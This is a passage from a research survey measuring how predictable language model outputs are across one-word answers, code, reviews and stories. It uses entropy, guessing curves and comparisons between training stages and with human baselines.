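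Models still differ enough to be told apart. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), a follow-up with the same prompts, used 40 one-word answers to identify which of 94 models had produced them, and was right 92.5% of the time. Models can share a guess list and still be identifiable because small differences add up. Picking one model out of 94 takes lg 94, or 6.6 bits, so the 40 answers need to supply only about 0.16 bits each.

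Much of that information comes from the less common answers. On a subset of 66 prompts, Parikh identified 92% of models from the full counts of their answers, but only 76% from their most common answers alone. A guessing list shared across models should therefore work well for the first few guesses, while a record of the model's own answers matters more for later ones.

### People are harder to guess

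For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with norms that psychologists had collected from American students around 2004. The students listed as many members of a category as they could, and the comparison uses only the first item on each list. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Treated as success rates for one guess, these percentages correspond to 0.54 and 1.47 bits.

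Models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. For example, only 31% of people named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but models gave it in only 3 of 828 answers. The two exceptions were occupations, which was nearly a tie, and countries. People's answers were more concentrated for countries because 66% of the students named the United States, where they lived. Models named it in 2 of 820 answers.

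The comparison isn't a matched experiment. The students were starting a long list, while the models gave a single word. Six of the categories needed a separate run with the norms' exact wording, and that run covered only 44 models. The shared categories also tend to have obvious examples. The students were a narrow group, so a broader sample of people would probably be even more varied.

Each person also gave one answer, while each model gave eight, so Parikh repeated the comparison with one vote per model on the 14 categories with full human data. The gap remained, with top answers receiving 75% of models' votes and 34% of people's. Models and people had the same top answer in only 5 of these categories, although 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one person had given. A guess list made from people's answers would usually include the model's answer, but often not in first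 place.

### Following the answers through training

To find out when models acquire these favourites, Parikh ran the same prompts on open models with public checkpoints from each stage of training, 20 times per prompt. The table gives the average Shannon entropy of each checkpoint's answers, with the share that matched the 105 models' most common answer in brackets:

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
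|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 bits (23%) | 1.35 bits (54%) | 1.15 bits (58%) | 1.09 bits (57%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 bits (25%) | 1.87 bits (37%) | 1.49 bits (43%) | 1.43 bits (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 bits (5%) | 2.93 bits (22%) | 2.88 bits (19%) | 3.00 bits (18%) |

SFT causes the largest drop in all three, as it did in most of the models in the previous section. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, SFT accounts for 88% of the total drop. Tülu 3 regains a little diversity after SFT, with its answers matching the panel's favourites less often at each later stage and its entropy ending slightly higher.

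Together, the entropies and the shares in brackets put limits on a guessing metric, the success rate of the best first guess. For samples of twenty answers, an average entropy of 3.19 bits means that the favourite answer's average share is at most about 39%, a limit set by the extreme case in which one answer repeats and all the others appear once. The best first guess therefore succeeds at most about 39% of the time against the 32B base model. Against the finished model it succeeds at least 57% of the time, because guessing the panel's favourite answer already works that often. By this measure, tuning clearly made the model easier to guess.

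The change may partly reflect a difference in format. Parikh sampled the base models as raw text continuations and the tuned models as chat replies, so some of the base models' variety may come from failing to answer the question. The small sample, however, may make the change look smaller than it is. Twenty answers can't have a plug-in entropy above 4.3 bits, and Tülu's base model is close enough to this limit that its true entropy is probably higher.

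#### Favourites the base model already had

A second test avoids the format problem by using token probabilities. For each category, Parikh took about six of the panel's most common answers and checked how each model ranked them. The base models ranked the panel's most common answer first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. OLMo 3.1 32B did so in 68% of categories both before and after SFT, but that answer's share of the combined probability of all the answers tested rose from 44% to 58%.

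This supports the idea that tuning mostly strengthens preferences the base model already had. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from controlled SFT experiments. However, Parikh's test covers only a few candidates, all popular with other models, so it can't detect a base model's preference for any other answer.

Serendipity fits this account less well. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never produced it in 199 valid answers to "Pick a word". After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, but some of those examples include a simulated tool that returns random words, and serendipity is the word it returns most often. Parikh treats this as a correlation, and testing for a causal link would require retraining the model without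 those examples.

Later training can also make a model much less predictable. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model, but v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories and v3.2 in only 7. The surprisal of v3.2 was 3.23 bits, twice the 1.61 bits of v3-0324. At a requested temperature of 0, the gap shrank to about half a bit, so most of the difference was in how widely v3.2 spread its answers.

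### Effects of the service

A model's score depends partly on the company that runs it. When Parikh repeated the study at a requested temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 services, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, returned answers as varied as before. If a service ignores the requested temperature, outsiders don't know which temperature produced the answers, and a low one would make a model look repetitive regardless of its training.

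Reasoning also makes answers more conventional. Parikh tested 25 models twice, once with their default reasoning settings and once with reasoning switched off. Average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the defaults and 2.10 bits without reasoning, and it was lower with the defaults for 22 of the 25 models. Differences between two commercial models may therefore come from their default reasoning settings.

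How a model is run can affect its surprisal as much as a stage of training does. The finished version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had a surprisal of 3.57 bits when Parikh ran it locally at reduced numerical precision, but 1.90 bits through a commercial service. The scores for the training stages can therefore be compared with one another, but not with the panel's scores. Some services also appear to add hidden text to the prompt. A one-line question counted as 1,247 input tokens for Grok 4.7, compared with 12 for GPT-4o.

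The shared favourites seem fairly stable. Parikh tested 41 models in both July and the autumn of 2026, and the most common answer across them changed for only 2 of 31 prompts. A guess list from July would therefore still have worked well three months later.

### Guessing curves from the public transcripts

Parikh has published all the answers, so researchers could plot several guessing curves that the study doesn't report. The most reliable would show how well a list of guesses made from other models' answers works against each model. For each model, a researcher could rank the answers of the other 104, ideally leaving out close relatives, and test the list on that model's 768 answers. Blocki and Liu's method would give a lower bound on the average success rate for any number of guesses, with a margin of about 4 percentage points.

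Guessing curves based on a model's own answers would be much shorter. With eight runs, the plug-in min-entropy for any one prompt can't exceed 3 bits. But averaging over prompts would give a useful estimate of the success rate for one guess. If the model's most common answer to each prompt were chosen from four runs and tested on the other four, there would be 384 test answers per model, for a margin of error of about 6 points. Comparing this success rate with the rate for guesses taken from other models' lists would distinguish how often a model repeats itself from how often it agrees with other models.

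The training checkpoints have 20 answers per prompt, enough to test short lists of guesses at every stage. They would also allow a rough version of the test at the end of the previous section, in which a guesser tries to guess the tuned model's answers in the base model's order. Token probabilities would give a better list, because 20 answers are too few to rank the base model's rarer choices. OLMo 3.1 32B has roughly 200 answers to "Pick a word" at each stage, which would support a longer curve for that prompt only.

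Bruckner has also published the raw data, which contain up to 30 answers per combination of model, task and language. They would give better curves for individual models than Parikh's eight runs. But the data include no base models, so they can't show what tuning changed.

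## Code: algorithms, program structure and repeated choices

A guessing curve for code depends heavily on what counts as the same program. Unlike a guess at a one-word answer, which is either right or wrong, a guess at a program can have the right method and still get nearly every character wrong.

### Four levels of sameness

Suppose the task is to write a program that lists the prime numbers below n. Researchers can compare two solutions by their text, syntax tree, algorithm or behaviour (their outputs on the test inputs). Renaming a variable changes only the text, while replacing a loop with recursion also changes the syntax tree. If solutions are grouped by algorithm, programs that test each number for divisors form one class, and programs that cross out multiples (the sieve of Eratosthenes) form another.

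If a problem has one right output, all correct programs behave alike, so the valid-only curve is flat at 0 bits at the level of behaviour. Comparing programs at the level of the algorithm is then usually more informative. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) proposes a finer definition of behaviour that compares the intermediate solutions a program passes through, so two sorting programs that return the same list can still differ.

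Tests suit a valid-only curve because they determine which programs belong on it without human judgment, and the same tests apply to a base model and its tuned version. But they don't show which method a program uses. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a HumanEval problem about primes. The model used the sieve in all five runs when the prompt stressed performance, and tested for divisors in all five when it stressed readability. Every program passed, so pass@k was the same in both cases.

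The set of valid programs also depends on how strict the tests are. When Narula and colleagues added stress tests, such as a tree 2,000 levels deep, 26.5% of the simple recursive programs failed. A curve based on the stricter tests would leave those programs out.

### Fewer failures and more duplicates

Behaviour is a useful level of comparison when a task leaves the program's purpose open. Shypula and colleagues' tasks specify only an input format and a function signature, so two working programs can compute entirely different things. Their diversity score for valid programs is the share of pairs that behave differently, which is one minus the collision probability. They found that reinforcement learning makes valid programs more alike than SFT does, which means it leads to a higher collision probability. The published effect sizes are in standard deviations, so readers can't convert them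 to bits.

Every kind of tuning raised the combined score for validity and variety above the base model's. Reinforcement learning also scored clearly higher than SFT, but DPO did not.

As printed in the paper, the combined score counts a pair with one working and one broken program as different. So a model whose working programs are all identical would score about 0.5 if half its programs failed and 0 if none did. Reporting the share of valid programs next to a curve computed only from valid programs avoids this problem.

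Small models may be the best way to generate many different programs with little compute. With 32 samples per task, models with around 500 million parameters often produced the largest number of distinct working programs relative to their size.

### Solutions from people and from models

Neither base nor tuned models show how varied solutions could be, so some researchers compare models with people. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) took 100 easy problems from the contest site Codeforces and compared 20 correct human solutions for each with correct solutions from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, models from 2023 and 2024. The models' solutions used a narrower range of algorithms. A plagiarism detector scored the human solutions zero on every problem and gave the models' solutions very high scores.

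The models' programs were correct more than twice as often as the average human submission, and the correct ones ran faster and used less memory. Wu and colleagues argue that this kind of narrowing can be an improvement, since people want correct and efficient code. But many companies could end up with the same code and the same security flaws.

#### How DivAlgo judges algorithms

A newer and much larger comparison comes from Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*. Their benchmark contains 7,623 contest problems with correct C++ solutions by people, and they reserved 1,000 of these problems for testing. They judged algorithmic difference as follows:

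1. Language models rated pairs of solutions as identical, a variation, distinct or very distinct.
2. The researchers trained an embedding model on 14,195 of these ratings, so that solutions with different algorithms would get different embeddings.
3. They used the resulting similarities to calculate a Vendi Score for each set of correct solutions.
4. Separately, a language model labelled solutions with 13 broad approaches (such as greedy search or dynamic programming), 64 techniques and 22 data structures.

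The embedding model is only a rough measure of how different two programs are. Given one pair that six language models labeled different and one they labeled alike, it ranked the first pair as less similar about 73% of the time. Human labels might not have been much better. Jangra and Muresan report that in *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* (Lee, Chon and colleagues, 2025), agreement between human annotators fell from 0.58 to 0.25 as the programs' texts grew less similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

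#### What the 24 models produced

Jangra and Muresan tested two Gemini models and 22 open models, with 50 independent solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.8. They kept only solutions that passed every test. To compare models with people fairly, they also calculated scores for equal numbers of solutions:

| Source of solutions | Vendi Score at matched size |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, independent samples | 4.18 |
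| Gemma 4 31B, independent samples | 4.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, five solutions in one reply | 7.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B, each solution after the first must differ from the earlier ones | 8.83 |
| All 24 models pooled, independent samples | 6.69 |
| Three models pooled, with prompts for variety | 9.53 |

Human solutions scored about 13 on the problems in the first four rows, so Gemini 3.8 Flash had about 31% of the human score. Asking Gemma for a different approach each time raised its score to 70.5% of the human score on 412 problems with at least 25 correct solutions each from humans and Gemma. Higher temperatures helped less. However, asking for different approaches makes the outputs depend on each other, so it doesn't change how easy the model's first answer is to guess.

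A pool of models is in one respect a fairer comparison than a single model, because the human solutions also come from many authors, but the pool of 24 models still reached only about half the human score. Pooling three models that were already prompted for variety added only 0.70 to the best single model's score, at three times the cost.

The human score may be too high. The problems had a median of about 185 correct solutions each, but the reference sets contain about 26, and the paper doesn't make clear how the researchers chose those 26. An earlier step deliberately selected dissimilar solutions. If the reference sets came from that step, they would exaggerate how varied ordinary human solutions are.

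Models tended to use the approaches that were popular with people. For each problem, Jangra and Muresan chose two human solutions with different algorithms, then measured what share of the other human solutions and what share of the model solutions resembled each one. The human and model shares had an average correlation of 0.695. A guess list based on people's programs might therefore work fairly well for guessing models' programs, perhaps better than the students' lists did for one-word answers.

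Models also had trouble leaving their usual approach. In a separate test, the researchers asked for solutions that used one of the two human approaches. The share of solutions that matched the request rose from 91.5% to 93.8% when they asked for the approach a model already favoured, and from 15.4% to 34.7% when they asked for the other one.

The published results don't give the probability of a model's most common approach, and readers can't recover class counts from a Vendi Score. The two unprompted match rates add up to more than 100%, presumably because one program can have labels from both approaches, so the 91.5% figure can't be treated as the success rate of one guess. Calculating the probability of the most common approach would require assigning each program to exactly one class and counting the programs in each class for each problem. The study also doesn't compare base models with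 their tuned versions, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from tuning.

### Book reviews before and after tuning

The other half of the study by Wu and colleagues does include a base model. They asked models for up to ten reviews of each of 742 books and used a classifier to label each review as positive or negative. The table shows the share of books with an average above 0.95, which for ten or fewer reviews means that every review was positive:

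| Source | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 5.9% |
| Vicuna 13B (Llama 2 after SFT) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat (after RLHF) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The table gives a very coarse guessing metric, the success rate of someone who always guesses "positive". That guess would be right for at least 82.1% of Llama 2 Chat's reviews, averaged over books, and for all of GPT-4's. Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person reduced the share of books with only positive reviews to 58.1%, still far above the human figure.

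Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF reduces diversity the most. The comparison supports this only weakly, because different teams tuned Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat on different data.

### When tuning brings models closer to people

The best evidence that tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's output comes from Skobelev and colleagues, who trained models on large samples of human answers. Their ratio of collision probabilities is above 1 when a model repeats itself more than people do and below 1 when it varies more.

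#### A limit on the gap

The team proved that the collision probabilities of a human distribution p and a model q can't be far apart if the model fits the human data well:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The proof is short:

1. A collision is an event involving two draws. Its probability under p and under q can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions over pairs, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.
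2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that total variation distance is at most √(KL/2).
3. The KL divergence for two independent draws is twice the divergence for one, so the factor of 2 cancels.

The same reasoning applies to guessing. A list of β guesses is a set of answers, so the best success rates for β guesses against p and q differ by at most √(KL/2). If the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, the collision probabilities differ by at most 0.14 and the success rates by at most 0.10.

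The limit is usually useless for long outputs. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 3 nats over a 300-token program. A limit above 1 rules nothing out. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the limit isn't informative for their code experiment.

Too little training data can make a model either too varied or too repetitive. The team trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. On the smallest datasets, models that started from random weights were too varied, while models that had first learned to favour common tokens were too repetitive.

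#### Survey answers

For the survey experiments, Skobelev and colleagues used two Gemma and two Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then asked a multiple-choice question from the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey or the American National Election Studies. The researchers read the probability of each option directly from the model, so the model's figures have no sampling error. They compared these probabilities with the answers of at least 60 real respondents from the same group.

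Three of the models started out too repetitive, but the smaller Qwen model was already close to the human level, with median ratios of 0.99 to 1.10. A small amount of training made it worse, and its ratio on the General Social Survey rose as high as 2.22. With more than roughly 3,000 training examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Results were only slightly worse for respondents left out of training.

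A model with a ratio of 1 can still give different answers from people, since two distributions can be equally concentrated on different options. But training also moved the models' distributions closer to people's. After training on all the data, the median total variation distance was between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on the model and survey. For a typical question, a guesser's success rate against the model would be within about 11 percentage points of the rate against people, for any number of guesses.

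#### Programs from CodeNet

The code experiment used accepted Python solutions from CodeNet, a collection of contest submissions. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem before and after training. Exact repeats are too rare to count, so the team measured average similarity instead. They counted the smallest number of edits that turns one syntax tree into the other, divided it by the total number of nodes in both trees and subtracted the result from 1. The table compares each model on the same problems before and after training:

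| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Programs that parse, before | Programs that parse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |

All four ratios moved closer to 1, but only Gemma 3 became much more varied. The two Qwen models became less varied, and much of their earlier variety may have come from bad programs, since the count included any program that parsed, even if it didn't solve the problem. The sampling settings also differed between models because the larger Qwen model wrote out its reasoning by default and the smaller one didn't. The evidence that tuning can restore lost variety is therefore stronger for survey answers than for code.

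#### Why preference tuning remains an open question

All four models had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiments show that SFT on human answers can correct a narrow distribution. They don't show that the earlier tuning was harmless, and none of the experiments adds preference tuning. Ordinary SFT data also differs from the data used here, since much of it is selected or model-written answers rather than a representative sample of what people would say.

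The bound doesn't help here either, because it shows that a model will be about as varied as people if its distribution approaches theirs, and preference tuning aims at a distribution reshaped by rewards. Skobelev and colleagues separate the part of the gap caused by this objective, which can remain however much data there is, from the part caused by imperfect training.

### Invented packages and default secrets

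Guess numbers bear directly on security when a model writes names or secrets into code. For example, if a model recommends a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish a harmful package under that name. The work factor is then the number of names an attacker would have to register to cover a given share of the invented recommendations.

Several studies measure how often models invent packages. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) tested models that are now old and found that the share of Python requests that produced at least one invented package ranged from 2.4% to 46.2% across models, with GPT-4o at 3.5%. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 48% of the roughly 100,000 packages that a small Qwen model recommended didn't exist.

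The rate at which a model invents package names doesn't show how predictable those names are. Suppose two models each invent a package name in 20% of their replies. If the first always invents the same name, someone who registers that name matches 20% of its replies. If the second chooses evenly among 1,000 names, registering one of them matches only 0.02%. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to repeat each request many times and count how often each name appears.

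Agreement between models can also be misleading. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), ten of twelve prompts about nonexistent JavaScript packages each fooled at least 16 of 17 models. But the prompts supplied the package names, so the result doesn't show that the models would invent the same ones.

The closest measurement of how often models repeat default secrets is Irregular's password test, in which one string made up 36% of Claude's answers. A password inside a configuration file could repeat more or less often, because the surrounding code changes the model's distribution over passwords.

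### A worked conversion for one search task

Narula and colleagues published the share of programs that used each algorithm, along with the number of runs, so readers can recover the counts. One task was to find a short string inside a longer text. The team ran it 35 times with no extra instruction and 35 times with a note that memory was scarce:

| Algorithm | No extra instruction | Memory is scarce |
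|---|---|---|
| Python's built-in search | 16 | 2 |
| Simple scan | 14 | 31 |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | 5 | 1 |
| Another method | 0 | 1 |
| Success rate, 1 guess | 45.7% | 88.6% |
| Success rate, 3 guesses | 100% | 97.1% |
| Min-entropy | 1.13 bits | 0.18 bits |

These are plug-in estimates from the published shares. With the memory note, a first guess of the simple scan is right in 31 of 35 cases. Three guesses cover 34 of 35, although the third could be either of two methods that each appeared once.

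The 35 runs were not independent. Five commercial models produced 25 of them by answering five times each at a temperature of 0, and a model's repeated runs usually gave the same algorithm. The other ten came from ten local configurations, some of which were versions of the same model. If the runs had been independent, the exact 95% confidence intervals for the memory version would be 73% to 97% for one guess and 85% to 99.9% for three.

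If all 15 configurations are weighted equally, the success rate is between 73% and 95% for one guess and between 93% and 99% for three. The exact values depend on which configurations produced the exceptions, which can't be determined from the published totals. At the lower end of the one-guess range, 11 of the 15 configurations would have used the simple scan. If the 15 are treated as a sample of models in general, that result is compatible with any rate from about 45% to 92%.

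Labelling errors add further doubt. The program that identified the algorithms labelled 87 of a sample of 100 programs correctly. At that rate, four or five of the 35 labels would be wrong, which is about the number of programs that didn't use the simple scan.

Like Parikh's pooled one-word answers, these counts mix repetition within models with agreement between them. They include no base models, so they don't measure the effect of tuning. Narula and colleagues also looked at repetition within single models, running Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o 20 times each on six other combinations of task and instruction, again at a temperature of 0. In every case, each model used one algorithm in all 20 runs, so one guess from earlier runs would normally be enough. In one case, though, GPT-4o had used three algorithms in its five runs in the main experiment, and none of them appeared in the 20 later runs,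 so a guess list made from the first five would have failed every time. The researchers suspect that the model behind the service had changed.

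## Prose: stories, openings and open-ended requests

A language model almost never writes exactly the same story twice, so the min-entropy of whole texts is a poor measure of diversity. If K stories are all different, the plug-in estimate reaches its maximum of lg K. A thousand different stories therefore give about 10 bits, whether the model wrote a thousand plots or one plot in a thousand wordings. Using token probabilities doesn't solve this, because they also reflect differences in wording.

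### Guessing a feature of the text

The alternative is to guess one feature of the text. Useful features include the opening words, the main character's name, the type of plot, the stance on a question, and the cluster of texts with similar meanings to which the text belongs. Each value of the feature is then an answer class. For the book reviews in the previous section, the feature was stance, and "positive" was one guess.

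Each text needs exactly one value for the feature. "The main character's first name" meets this condition if "no name" counts as a value. "A name that appears in the story" doesn't, because a story can contain both Elias and Mara. Researchers can still measure how often at least one guess from a list is right, but this rate is no longer the sum of the individual guesses' success rates, and the formulas for effective key length don't apply.

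### Elias, the lighthouse keeper

Some features of model-written stories are very easy to guess. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model, using five prompts such as "Write a story." They then looked for recurring names, places and professions:

| Guess | Stories containing at least one of the words |
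|---|---|
| "lighthouse" | 51.2% |
| "lighthouse", "keeper" or "Elias" | 66.6% |
| 11 core words | 88.3% |
| 61 words | 98% |

If "lighthouse", "keeper" and "Elias" occurred independently, at least one of them would appear in about 81% of stories. The real figure is lower because the words tend to occur together. Adding up the bits for names, places and professions would therefore make the stories look more varied than they are.

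Titles give a cleaner measurement because each story has only one. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", so the min-entropy of its titles is 0.84 bits.

These habits don't come from ordinary fiction. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of contemporary novels. In OLMo 3's public tuning data, the core words appear in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the DPO stories and 10.9% of the reinforcement learning stories. The rise suggests the later stages contribute, but Hamilton and Mimno didn't generate stories from base models or retrain any models, so they can't show which stage created the habits.

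*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) is a larger study of names, covering 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. The chance that two characters from a model's stories share a name, called the collision probability, averaged 7.3%. The most common name's share lies between the collision probability and its square root, so guessing that name would be right between 7% and 27% of the time on average.

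The same study shows how a guess list can go out of date. When the researchers banned the best-known names, the models began repeating other names, and the share of their names that appear in civil registries fell by more than half. Someone guessing from the old list would conclude that the models had become unpredictable, but a list made from new stories would still predict the names.

According to *Echoes in AI* (2025), plot elements in Llama 3's stories also reappear often in its other attempts and in GPT-4's, while human stories often contain elements that the models rarely or never produce. The study scores how unusual each story is, so it doesn't give the share of stories that have each plot, which a guessing curve would need.

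### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

The best-known evidence on open-ended requests comes from Jiang and colleagues, whose metaphors about time appeared in the first section. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and sorted them into 17 subcategories, then compared models on a subset of 100. Their main results use the similarity of embeddings:

- Within one model, the average similarity of responses to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.
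- Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.
- Among the 50 most similar responses to a query, out of 1,250 from 25 models, about eight models were represented on average.
- With min-p sampling, a cutoff meant to add variety, 81% of pairs still exceeded 0.7 and 61.2% exceeded 0.8.

The team also collected 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each item. Scoring models and AI judges agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues argue that scoring models fail to treat equally good answers as equal. If so, the scoring models would create the small reward differences that GX-Chen and colleagues argue can leave a tuned model with a single answer.

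Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of answers to different prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that any two sensible answers to the same prompt would be more similar than that. They instead compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Of these pairs, 20% had a similarity above 0.8 when a language model sorted the ideas, and 32% did when the ideas were sorted by embedding clusters. Jiang and colleagues' figure of 61.2% is still two to three times as high, so part of the effect remains.

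These figures can be used to estimate how often one guess at a model's idea would succeed. If 20% of different-idea pairs pass the threshold, just over half of all pairs must share an idea for the total to reach 61.2%, even if every same-idea pair passes. If 32% pass, at least 43% of all pairs must share an idea. The most common idea is at least as probable as a pair sharing an idea, so one guess would succeed at least 43% of the time on average. This estimate is rough because the two sets of pairs come from different selections of models and different sampling settings.

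#### A guessing curve for metaphors about time

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 labelled nearly all of the comparisons. Some models offered a menu of several metaphors, but the published counts show which one came first, and that gives each response a single value:

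| First comparison | Responses | Success rate with this guess added |
|---|---|---|
| River | 570 | 76.1% |
| Sculptor | 64 | 84.6% |
| Pickpocket | 56 | 92.1% |
| Weaver | 29 | 96.0% |
| Others | 30 | 100% |

The min-entropy is 0.39 bits. Leaving out the menus raises the river's share to 85.1% and lowers the min-entropy to 0.23 bits.

Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant answer and a long tail in their own 2,150 responses from 43 models. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the responses, thieves in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%.

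Time is also an unusually predictable topic. Across 12 topics, the share of the most common idea averaged 39%, ranging from 23% for nature to 72% for change (2.1 to 0.5 bits). These shares pool 15 models, so a guesser who knew a particular model's most common ideas could do better.

Neither team has a human baseline, and people may also favor the river metaphor, because they have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. They suggest that a future comparison use the share of answers that give the most common metaphor, which is the success rate of one guess.

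### NoveltyBench and model size

*NoveltyBench* includes a small human comparison. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues wrote 100 prompts, and eight of the researchers answered each one. Another 1,000 prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations. The team used the trained classifier described earlier to decide whether two answers differ. The paper reports the classifier's accuracy as 79% in the main text but 71% in an appendix.

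The eight people gave more distinct answers than eight samples from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro. Asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o responses printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. The eight were all researchers at one institution, so a broader group would probably vary more. But each person would probably name the same car if asked again, so the test compares one model with a group rather than with one person.

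The team also drew ten samples per prompt from 20 tuned models. As in Parikh's data, the number of different answers, d, limits the share of the most common one, which here appears between 10/d and 11 − d times:

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Possible average share of the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 18–53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 31–78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 33–80% |
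| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 15–43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 19–58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 40–85% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 31–78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 57–92% |

Larger models in a family often gave fewer different answers, but Llama's 405B model was more varied than its 70B model, and GPT-4o was slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini. The ranges for the smallest and largest Gemma models overlap, so these counts don't prove that the larger one is easier to guess on the first try. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's top answer clearly made up a larger share of its samples than Llama 3.2 1B's did, since the ranges for those two models don't overlap.

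### Verbalized Sampling and the shape of the curve

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tried Verbalized Sampling, which asks for a list of answers (usually five) with their probabilities, on poems, stories and jokes. It raised mean embedding distance to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary prompting. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Ordinary prompt | Plain list | List with probabilities |
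|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list gave most of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, where the stated probabilities seem to matter.

Verbalized Sampling also preserved more diversity during tuning. In a test of poem variety with Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, the base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while Verbalized Sampling kept it near 30% throughout.

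Any method that asks for a list flattens the head of the distribution almost automatically. If each list contains five different answers, no answer can make up more than 20% of the pooled outputs, so their min-entropy is at least 2.3 bits. A model that returned the same five stories every time would reach that figure, even though five guesses would cover everything it wrote. Only a rise at the right end of the curve would show that the method had also lengthened the tail.

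In the study by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, collision probability fell by 89% on average when a model wrote stories with placeholders and then proposed sets of names with probabilities. Collision probability depends mostly on the common names, so this is good evidence that the head of the distribution became flatter. Adding a running count that penalised names already in use brought the collision probability down to 0.4%.

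On 40 questions such as "Name a US state", Verbalized Sampling covered more of the correct answers in 100 responses than ordinary prompting did, so the tail grew, but stating probabilities may not be the reason. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o reached 94.1% coverage on simple questions when asked for up to 1,000 answers in plain lists, and 92.2% when it also stated probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 96.5% without probabilities and 97.8% with them.

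For stories, embedding distances can't separate the two effects. In one printed example, three stories from ordinary prompting all begin with a woman called Elara vanishing, while three from Verbalized Sampling feature an email, a dying star and a DJ. This suggests a flatter head, but measuring the tail would require counting plots across hundreds of stories.

Rewording the prompt can have a similar effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for surprising metaphors, the top idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas didn't clearly rise.

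### A protocol for one story prompt

None of these studies plots feature curves for a base model and its tuned version. A researcher could do so for one prompt as follows:

1. Give both models the same plain text to continue, such as "Here is a short story." Then run the tuned model again in its usual chat format. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that chat templates themselves make story completions more alike, even at high temperatures, so the extra run helps to separate the format from the training.
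2. Draw 1,000 stories under each condition, in separate runs, at a temperature of 1 and without cutoffs. Record the share of outputs that are actually stories.
3. Label the first three words, the main character's first name and the type of plot, using a fixed list of about 20 plots. Software can extract the opening, and a language model that doesn't know the source can label the rest. Check 100 labels by hand.
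4. Split each set of stories in half at random. Rank the feature values by frequency in one half and test that list on the other.
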